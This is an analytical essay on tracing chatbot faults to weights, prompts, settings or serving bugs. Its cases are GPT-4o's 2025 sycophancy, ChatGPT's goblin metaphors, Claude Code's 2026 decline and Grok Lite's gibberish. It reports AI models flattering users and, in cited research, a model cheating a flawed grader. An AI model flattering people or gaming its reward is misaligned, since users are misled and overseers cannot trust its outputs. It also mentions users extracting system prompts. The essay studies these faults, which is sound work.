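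For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams took apart the new version that Monday and traced the flattery to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's post but doesn't independently confirm it, because the information still came from people inside the company.

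It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs data was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the feedback less directly or given it less weight.

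OpenAI attributes a smaller role to memory, the information ChatGPT stores about a user. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could have contributed through training, since the update changed how the model was trained to use memories, and through the model's input, where the service places those memories. OpenAI didn't separate the two effects.

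### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered subjects such as math, coding and chat performance. None of the tests that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, rather than problems with ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a restaurant. The good results are therefore little evidence about flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

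The A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version, had a different weakness. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of replies, and how people used the product. Training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, so a good thumbs score partly measured how well that training had worked and could not independently show whether the training was a good idea.

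The selection process may have added to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions, chose a handful based on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version. A company that picks the best-liked of several models will tend to pick a flattering one, even if none of them was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

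Nothing suggests that the A/B test measured users' preferences inaccurately, and people probably did like HH. The complaints came from vocal users, who may have been a minority, and users who enjoyed the compliments had no reason to report them. OpenAI acknowledges this in its shorter post, where it blames a focus on short-term feedback.

Testers who chatted with the model before launch could notice problems that no metric covered. But OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, because some of those with misgivings were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had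 a more specific warning than its post implies.

### The line that looked guilty

As the first fix went out, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote, which suggested that the prompt was to blame. Willison asked whether anyone had captured the prompt before and after the fix, and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had. In the comparison Willison published on April 29, the old version tells the model to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new version tells it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

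An outsider who saw only this had good reason to blame the prompt. The old line could plausibly cause flattery, since a person excited about a bad idea would get an excited answer. An OpenAI employee had blamed the system message, the company had replaced the line, and the chatbot had improved. The change to the weights was much harder to see. The next day Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the line was part of the fix, and wrote that "in the absence of a denial I've decided to believe that's what happened." He later added a correction to his first post because OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause.

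Others repeated the theory with varying caution. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* referred to a prompt change that "may have caused this." Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, also quoted the two versions but thought the trouble probably went deeper than a few words. The technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker was surer, writing in *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT* of "the leaked system prompt that set ChatGPT on its misguided approach." Glitchwire went furthest, describing the April 25 update itself as a change to GPT-4o's system message, although its article summarizes the post in which OpenAI describes retraining the model.

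People should have doubted the theory because the line was in ChatGPT's prompt before the update, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden change on April 25. A copy of the prompt that users extracted on March 27, four weeks earlier, already included it. CL4R1T4S (2025), Pliny's online collection of leaked prompts, also has nearly the same wording in a prompt for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, dated April 16.

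The prompt could still have contributed. In terms of the earlier distinction between a state and an event, the roles are reversed here, with the prompt as the state and the new weights as the event. A model newly trained to please might have taken the instruction to "match the user's vibe" much further than its predecessor did. OpenAI's denial, as Willison reports it, doesn't cover that possibility.

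### Why a prompt fix doesn't prove a prompt cause

Evidence favors an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the old prompt and the new training are equally likely to have caused the flattery. If the prompt was at fault, replacing it would reduce the flattery with a probability of, say, 90%. If the training was at fault, an explicit order not to flatter would still probably help, say with a probability of 80%. After seeing the improvement, the outsider should put the probability that the prompt was the cause at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

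The edit was also a poor test because OpenAI removed the instruction to match the user's tone and added one forbidding flattery at the same time. It also told the model to ask no more than one follow-up question unless the user wanted more, according to CL4R1T4S. Only deleting the old line would have been more informative. xAI did roughly that in February 2025, when it removed the instruction about Musk and Trump and Grok went back to its old answer.

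For the same reason, the recovery after the rollback doesn't prove that the weights were responsible, since the new prompt apparently stayed in place. But between the release and the rollback, all four combinations of old and new weights with the old and new prompt seem to have run in ChatGPT:

| | Earlier weights | April 25 weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | Until the release on April 24–25 | Until late on April 27 |
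| **New prompt** | After the rollback | From late on April 27 until the rollback |

OpenAI could have sampled replies from each of the four periods and estimated the effects of the weights and the prompt separately. The periods aren't perfectly comparable, because by Sunday many users had heard about the flattery and were trying to provoke it. Monday's changeover allows a cleaner comparison, because for about a day some users presumably had the old weights and others the new ones, under the same prompt. OpenAI has not published flattery rates for any of these periods.

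The training explanation is still clearly the better one. The flattery got worse when the weights changed, while the suspected line in the prompt had been there for weeks. OpenAI itself blamed the training, though blaming a careless prompt would have been less embarrassing than admitting that it had trained its main product badly and overruled its testers. The company also withdrew the update after editing the prompt, which it would have had little reason to do if the edit had solved the problem.

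OpenAI has since written in its system card for GPT-5 that prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than post-training. According to VentureBeat's paraphrase, Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for the model's behavior, told Reddit users that prompts were too blunt to teach a model something as subtle as how to disagree gracefully. Neither OpenAI nor Jang gave figures. Outside OpenAI, the developer Tim Duffy created *Syco-bench*, a set of tests that measures flattery with and without the prompt each company uses on its website. *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark paper, summarizes Duffy's finding as a slight increase in sycophancy from system prompts.

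This can't always be true, however. If xAI's account of the July 2025 incident is right, three lines of prompt were enough to make Grok praise Hitler. How much a prompt can do depends on the model and on what the prompt asks for.

A prompt fix may also hide part of a trained behavior. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a model instructed not to be sycophantic might learn not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious." Complaints would then stop while less obvious flattery continued. Nobody has shown that this happened with the Sunday edit.

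### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's post of May 2 is one of the most detailed accounts a company has given of a chatbot's misbehavior, but it contains almost no measurements. It omits how often HH and the previous version flattered users, how much weight the thumbs signal carried, and how much of the change came from memory or fresher data. It also doesn't specify what the prompt edit achieved beyond mitigating "much of the negative impact." In July, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

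Outside researchers couldn't settle the question because OpenAI withdrew the faulty version within days. Soon afterwards, VentureBeat covered a benchmark as a response to the scandal, but the benchmark had tested a version of GPT-4o from late 2024, before the update.

The rollback removed the increase in flattery that came with HH but left a model that was already too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept it to avoid losing gains in math, science and coding. GG was released at about the time of the oldest leaked prompt with the "vibe" line, so outsiders can't tell whether the line, the weights or both explain the flattery in that version.

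### Later measurements

OpenAI published its first figures on sycophancy in August 2025. In training GPT-5, it had scored sample replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, in effect adding a counterweight of the kind that the April update had weakened. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These results show that training can greatly reduce flattery. But the offline test was likely to favor GPT-5, because OpenAI had trained the model on a similar score. The GPT-4o in the comparison was also not the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

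Independent tests also find improvement, but failure rates are still high. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests models that carry long-term memories about a user, found sycophantic failures on the first attempt in 69.5% of cases for GPT-4o, 99% for Grok 4 and 36% for GPT-5.2, the best performer. By the third attempt, GPT-5.2 had failed in 59% of cases. Because the models had memories in every test, these rates don't show how much the memories added to the sycophancy.

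Pressure from the user matters too. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about a questionable practice in dementia care, in five versions with increasing social pressure, and scored each answer against seven quality criteria. GPT-5 met all seven in the mildest version and an average of four in the strongest. Mistral Large's average fell from 6.0 to 0.2.

Progress has not been steady across a company's models, either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini, so the second was worse than the first and the third returned to about the first one's level. The difference is statistically reliable but small. In 2026, Anthropic checked its own Claude with an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations it studied, with two subject areas as exceptions, according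 to a passage quoted by Willison. These studies define sycophancy differently, so their figures can't be compared. Even Duffy's four tests, which are part of one benchmark, don't correlate strongly with one another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that user feedback makes models flatter people. It reports three sycophancy benchmarks for each of three small open model families, nine comparisons in all, using the checkpoints their developers released after each stage of training. After the stage that trains on example answers, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the final versions. The next stage, which trains on people's preferences between pairs of replies, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

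This doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues asked where most of a model's sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the one before it. The open models are also far smaller than GPT-4o, and their developers did not train them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from hundreds of millions of users. Later training could still have a large effect in individual cases. OLMo 3, one of the models, agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6% of the time after learning from examples and 93.5% at the end of training. Most of that rise came after the preference stage, when its developers were rewarding answers that could be checked as right or wrong.

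If the same pattern holds for GPT-4o, the thumbs signal would have amplified a tendency the model had already learned from its training text and example answers. Removing the signal would then bring back the milder flattery of the earlier version, as Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates suggests. Yang and colleagues argue that developers who want less flattery should start with the data they select for the earlier training stages, and that those choices are more responsible for it than users who like compliments.

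## Can a fault that appears under one setting still come from training?

In the flattery case, the weights changed on a known date, while the suspected line in the prompt had been there for weeks. OpenAI's next odd fault looked more like a prompt problem. ChatGPT began using goblins in many of its metaphors, mostly under one optional setting. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins," according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). In *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, OpenAI traced the habit to training.

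### Why the prompt looked guilty

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, so the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, and it did not find the increases alarming at the time.

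After GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI and its users noticed a much bigger increase. This time OpenAI compared the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, each of which adds its own text to the system prompt. The Nerdy text told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

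The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. This is the ratio of mentions to responses for Nerdy (66.7 / 2.5) divided by the same ratio for everything else (33.3 / 97.5).

On that evidence alone, most investigators would blame the prompt. People who pick a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, but that could hardly explain a 78-fold difference. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's reasoning mode dropped. If Nerdy users' replies had then resembled everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, and the company could have ended its investigation.

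However, the comparison between personalities doesn't show that goblins had become more common from one model to the next. This increase made OpenAI suspect the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions.

### The reward that favored goblins

One of the reward signals in that training was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher.

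If the reward had no bias for or against the creature words, they would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the difference in scores was. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with the creature words scoring higher in 16, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

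The reward may have favored more playful answers in general and not the word "goblin" itself. The result is much the same, because reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded answer more likely, including that word. Another developer's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect with gibberish. Random tokens sometimes interrupted that model's reasoning, and training probably reinforced them because they appeared in some rewarded answers.

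The audit explained why Nerdy replies had more goblins but not why other replies did too. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. It had applied the reward only to samples with the prompt, yet mentions rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" in both. Every personality uses the same weights, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can do the same after others.

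The 78-fold figure was also misleading because it would stay the same if training raised the rate of goblin mentions by the same proportion everywhere. Suppose training triples the rate, from 2% to 6% of Nerdy replies and from 0.026% to 0.077% of the rest. (These rates are invented.) Nerdy replies gain four percentage points and the others gain a twentieth of a point. Because the others are far more numerous, Nerdy supplies only about two-thirds of the new goblin mentions. That share and the 78-fold ratio are both the same as before the weights changed.

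The figures for real chats don't match the training samples very well. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes shown in OpenAI's chart between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The rate was about 40 times higher than before under Nerdy and 1.64 times higher under the default setting. OpenAI doesn't explain how this fits with its finding from training or say which training run it tracked. The habit spread beyond Nerdy, but much less evenly in the released GPT-5.4 than that finding suggests.

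### From rewarded answers to the next model

OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit. The Nerdy reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in later practice answers. Engineers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample responses. A model trained on those examples learns to mention goblins even without the reward.

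OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company didn't say how many examples there were or measure how much of the habit they caused.

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence against the prompt as the explanation. ChatGPT never offered it with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. By then OpenAI had removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

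An outside experiment supports parts of this account. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. They repeated the training under 15 system prompts and tested each resulting model under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under the others.

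But when Zhao and colleagues trained under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed there, with a gap of 61.9 points between that prompt and the rest. They suggest that every model has a default character that influences its behavior under all prompts, so training under a prompt that evokes a similar character changes the model everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt changes it mainly under that prompt. Across their models, the further a training prompt was from the default, as measured by the model's internal activity, the less the habit tended to spread.

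If this carried over to ChatGPT, the Nerdy training alone should not have spread goblins very far. Another result from Zhao and colleagues may explain why they did spread. With three training prompts other than the default, a model trained on goblins only under the prompt mentioned them in 0.4% of replies elsewhere. When the model first received the same goblin training with no system prompt, that figure was 46.4%, and training under the prompt then raised it to 68%. So if a model already has a general habit, rewarding the habit under one personality may strengthen it everywhere. The reuse of goblin-filled answers may therefore have mattered more than OpenAI's account implies.

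Rewards may also spread a habit more readily than examples do. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning under a programmer prompt, with a flawed grader that the model could cheat. The trained model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. These results show that a trained habit can appear outside the setting it was trained in, but the models are far smaller than OpenAI's, so the results don't show how far the goblin habit should have spread in ChatGPT.

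Developers can limit such spread. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how Qwen3-4B behaved without a system prompt. This cut the model's goblin rate outside the training prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, without lowering the rate under the training prompt.

### What a line against goblins reveals

Most outsiders learned of the problem from the instruction OpenAI added to suppress it. OpenAI had published the code of Codex, and people noticed a strange prohibition in the instructions for GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) quoted it on April 28: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI explained on April 29 that employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex had immediately noticed its tendency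 to mention goblins, and that the company added the line because the model was already trained.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, had inferred part of this from the line alone. In a post quoted by Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), he wrote that system prompts are usually as short as possible, "so I assume it would otherwise mention goblins a lot."

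A corrective line like this is evidence of a fault in the weights. If another sentence in the prompt had caused the goblins, OpenAI could have deleted it, so an operator who writes a prohibition instead probably has nothing convenient to delete. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an operator may want to keep the sentence that causes the trouble and forbid only its side effect. Codex's instructions also told the model to match the tone of its answers to its personality, and a playful personality might lead it to mention goblins. Some readers thought the line was a joke, or that a tester had misunderstood "gremlin" as a programmer's word for a mysterious fault. Neither idea explains the pigeons as well as OpenAI's training data does.

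The line is also little evidence of how well it worked. OpenAI had tried to fix ChatGPT's flattery in a similar hurry in April 2025, with a prompt edit that only partly succeeded. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a trained behavior can survive an instruction against it. After they trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them. With a prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

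OpenAI published the line and also gave users a command that removes it. The command takes the GPT-5.5 instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", including both copies of the instruction, and starts Codex with what is left. Users can therefore run an ablation themselves by giving Codex the same tasks with and without the line and counting the mentions of creatures. The weights on OpenAI's servers are the same in both cases.

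If more goblins appear without the line, the line was suppressing them. But that wouldn't show that the goblins came from training, because the rest of Codex's prompt is still in place. To check that, the user would have to send GPT-5.5 the same tasks through the API with no system prompt. Both tests need many replies if the habit is rare. The command also selects GPT-5.5 by name, so it doesn't test newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which Willison has since covered, or show whether OpenAI's filtering worked.

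### Counting goblins from outside

All the figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI, which alone can see its users' conversations and its training data. The best outside support came from Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Arena posted a chart of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words. It said the chart confirmed the phenomenon and that there was "no anti-gremlin system instruction on our side." Arena's replies were generated outside ChatGPT and Codex, so OpenAI's prompts for those products could not have caused the goblins in them.

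*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of experiments on five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with and without the Codex prompt and with ten tries per question. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked for its favorite word starting with "g" and ending in "n", it mostly chose "garden", while the older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten tries. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester wrongly took these results as evidence against a cause in training, and suggested that the coding prompts were bringing the goblins out.

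The questions were poorly suited to revealing the fault. OpenAI's models tended to use goblins as metaphors in longer explanations, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten tries would also usually be too few to reveal an uncommon habit. A commenter on the post saw the habit without trying to trigger it. Their custom instructions asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humor, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins. After they told it they liked this, it mentioned goblins every other turn.

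The habit may also have started before OpenAI first measured it. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blogger, searched old conversations and thought the goblins had started with GPT-4o, well before GPT-5.1. The blogger connected them with the humor of Tumblr, where people call themselves goblins, and noted a reported 2024 deal that would have let OpenAI train on the site's posts. Only one person did this search, and the interface made it hard to check which model had written what. OpenAI concedes that the pattern "may have started earlier." If it did, the Nerdy reward strengthened a habit the model had already learned in earlier training, and removing that reward would not eliminate the goblins completely.

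## Can settings and software faults look like a worse model?

The goblins came mostly from training, though people suspected the prompt. In spring 2026, many Claude Code users made the opposite mistake when the tool became hasty and forgetful, concluding that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model behind it. In a post-mortem published on April 23, Anthropic attributed the problems to a lowered setting, a software bug and one instruction in the system prompt.

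### The three changes

| Change to Claude Code | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer, so the company made it the default. A model that reasons less before acting is more likely to settle for the first fix it finds, and users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic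 added notices and a menu to show people how to raise the effort, but most stayed on medium.

The bug came from an attempt to save money on long conversations. Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, including the model's earlier reasoning. To avoid processing all that text again, Anthropic's servers store the work already done in a cache, which they delete after a period of disuse. The next message after a long break is therefore expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which one such message in a 900,000-token conversation could use up a large part of a subscriber's allowance.

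Engineers intended the software to drop the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it keep dropping the reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Without a record of why it had chosen its approach, Claude repeated itself and used odd tools. The deletions also meant that each request no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

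The length limit was an instruction introduced with Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. The model was told to keep text between tool calls (its requests to read a file or run a program) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had noted that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so a cap could be expected to make it worse at them. A model can also use the text between tool calls to plan its next step and check the last one.

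### Why it looked like one long decline

The changes affected different people at different times. A user who had raised the effort by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before April 16. Someone who kept the default and returned to old sessions would have had two problems at once from March 26 to April 7. In public, users' complaints merged into one story of a model getting worse, even though the symptoms differed. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

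Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests missed the caching bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Many staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Even when engineers tried the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Some customers routinely returned to idle sessions, which Anthropic had treated as a corner case. Willison, commenting on Anthropic's post, counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he did more prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

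The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the 3% drop it caused only during the investigation, when they ran an ablation on a broader set of evaluations and one of them showed it. Anthropic published more about this than xAI did about its ablations of Grok's prompt, but it didn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop. A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model passes about half its tasks and the drop is three percentage points, engineers need roughly 2,200 runs with each prompt before the drop is twice the difference typically produced by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same result.

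The 3% figure also has little bearing on what most users had complained about, because it covers only the length limit, which came last and lasted four days. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the lower effort or the caching bug, which lasted for weeks.

### Had Anthropic weakened the model?

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Users had reasons to think so. On March 26, the day the caching bug shipped, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours because of growing demand. The bug also drained some allowances faster, but it was not public at the time. In response to the speculation, Anthropic said that its infrastructure was stretched but that the faults had specific technical causes.

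The main evidence that the model itself had not become worse is that the faults did not affect the API, where developers use the same weights with their own settings and prompts. This finding comes from Anthropic, and no outsider seems to have published a direct comparison of the two services from those weeks, though anyone with an API account could have made one.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD and a strong critic of Anthropic, filed a long complaint on April 2 based on 6,852 session files. On the forum Hacker News, a user claiming to be the report's author wrote that the model was sound and blamed a hidden limit on subscriptions that cut reasoning when servers were busy. That would be a configuration-level cause. Anthropic denied that it degrades models to cope with demand.

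The suspicion that Anthropic was economizing was partly right, though. All three changes were meant to reduce the time or tokens a reply took. Anthropic presented this as a benefit to users, who wait less and keep more of their allowance, but shorter replies are also cheaper for a company under strain. The post-mortem gives better evidence of what the changes did than of why the company wanted them.

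### What the complaints got right and wrong

Users identified the lower effort setting before the post-mortem came out. By April 14, Fortune (2026) was linking the complaints to that setting, which Anthropic had begun to reverse a week earlier. Anthropic credited people who posted specific, reproducible examples with allowing it to find the faults. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the explanation still came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

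Laurenzo's report had the most detail. It found that Claude had moved from reading files before acting toward editing them straight away, and that it stopped early more often. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but Laurenzo's report places a fall of about 67% in the depth of Claude's reasoning before the end of February, earlier than any of the three changes. On Hacker News, Cherny (posting as bcherny) named two other February changes. From February 9, Opus 4.6 decided for itself how long to think. A later update stopped showing users the full reasoning, so their saved logs no longer contained it, and he thought this had distorted the analysis. But a user who claimed to have written the report said they had turned off the model's ability to shorten its thinking, and had logs from before the reasoning disappeared. Nobody has published a test that settles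 the disagreement, so the post-mortem may not cover everything that users noticed.

The claims became cruder as the complaint spread. VentureBeat describes a viral post that presented a 67% drop as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. If the figure came from Laurenzo's report, it measured a drop in estimated reasoning, and a model that thinks a third as long does not necessarily make three times as many mistakes.

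The most widely shared benchmark result was weaker evidence. On April 12, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench test, reported that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3% and called the model "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened. Paul Calcraft, an outside software researcher, noticed that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer. The reported drop is also hard to attribute to the faults in Anthropic's post-mortem. Anthropic says it had fixed the effort setting and the bug by April 10 and did not introduce the length limit until April 16.

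Some individual subscribers may have stayed on medium effort for longer than the dates in the table suggest. VentureBeat quotes Claude Code's changelog as restoring high effort on April 7 for API-key, Team and Enterprise users and for customers of several cloud platforms. That list doesn't include individual subscribers, although the later post-mortem says the company reversed its decision to lower the default on April 7 and that all users "now" have the higher default.

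Other figures didn't measure what people took them to show. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. This compares three models that differ by a point or two, rather than one product before and after a fault. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure concerns a change over time, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's 3% without the tasks and the dates.

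Some of the apparent decline may also have come from changes in users' perceptions. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility of habituation, in which users notice flaws more once a tool no longer feels magical. Habituation could explain why complaints continue after a repair, but not why users reported that the tool forgot its own decisions after a short break. The caching bug does explain those reports.

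### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer, caused by faults in the serving software. Neither the weights nor any prompt had changed.

The earliest fault began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens. Its software mistakenly sent 0.8% of ordinary requests to those servers, which gave worse replies. A routine change on August 29 to how it spread traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message. Even a low error rate can affect that many people. Someone who sends 45 messages, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of this happening at least once. But the errors clustered, because a conversation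 that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so one user could get many bad replies while another got none.

On August 25, a faulty setting on one type of chip began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. This produced Thai characters in English replies and obvious syntax errors in code.

The last fault left the weights intact but affected how the software picks the next token. Two steps in the calculation used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most likely, so the software sometimes dropped the most likely token before making its choice. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. On August 26 they deployed what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending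 on factors such as how many requests the chips were handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company's first public explanation was too narrow. In late August, Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had described a bad software release that affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and was also withdrawing it from Opus 4. By mid-September, Anthropic was describing three faults, one of which had begun affecting Sonnet 4 on August 5.

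The location of the faults gives the company's account some support. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and the Thai characters and the token-picking bug did not occur there. This comparison also comes from Anthropic, but customers of those platforms had good reason to contradict it if it was false.

### The nonsense from Grok Lite

On August 19, 2026, users of Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began receiving long runs of unrelated words. One reply to a request for a PDF began "match it without your and they two for planets." According to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), there were no similar reports from Grok on X. TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* adds that the mobile apps seemed unaffected, that replies typically started sensibly before they became incoherent, and that the reports had stopped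 by that Friday.

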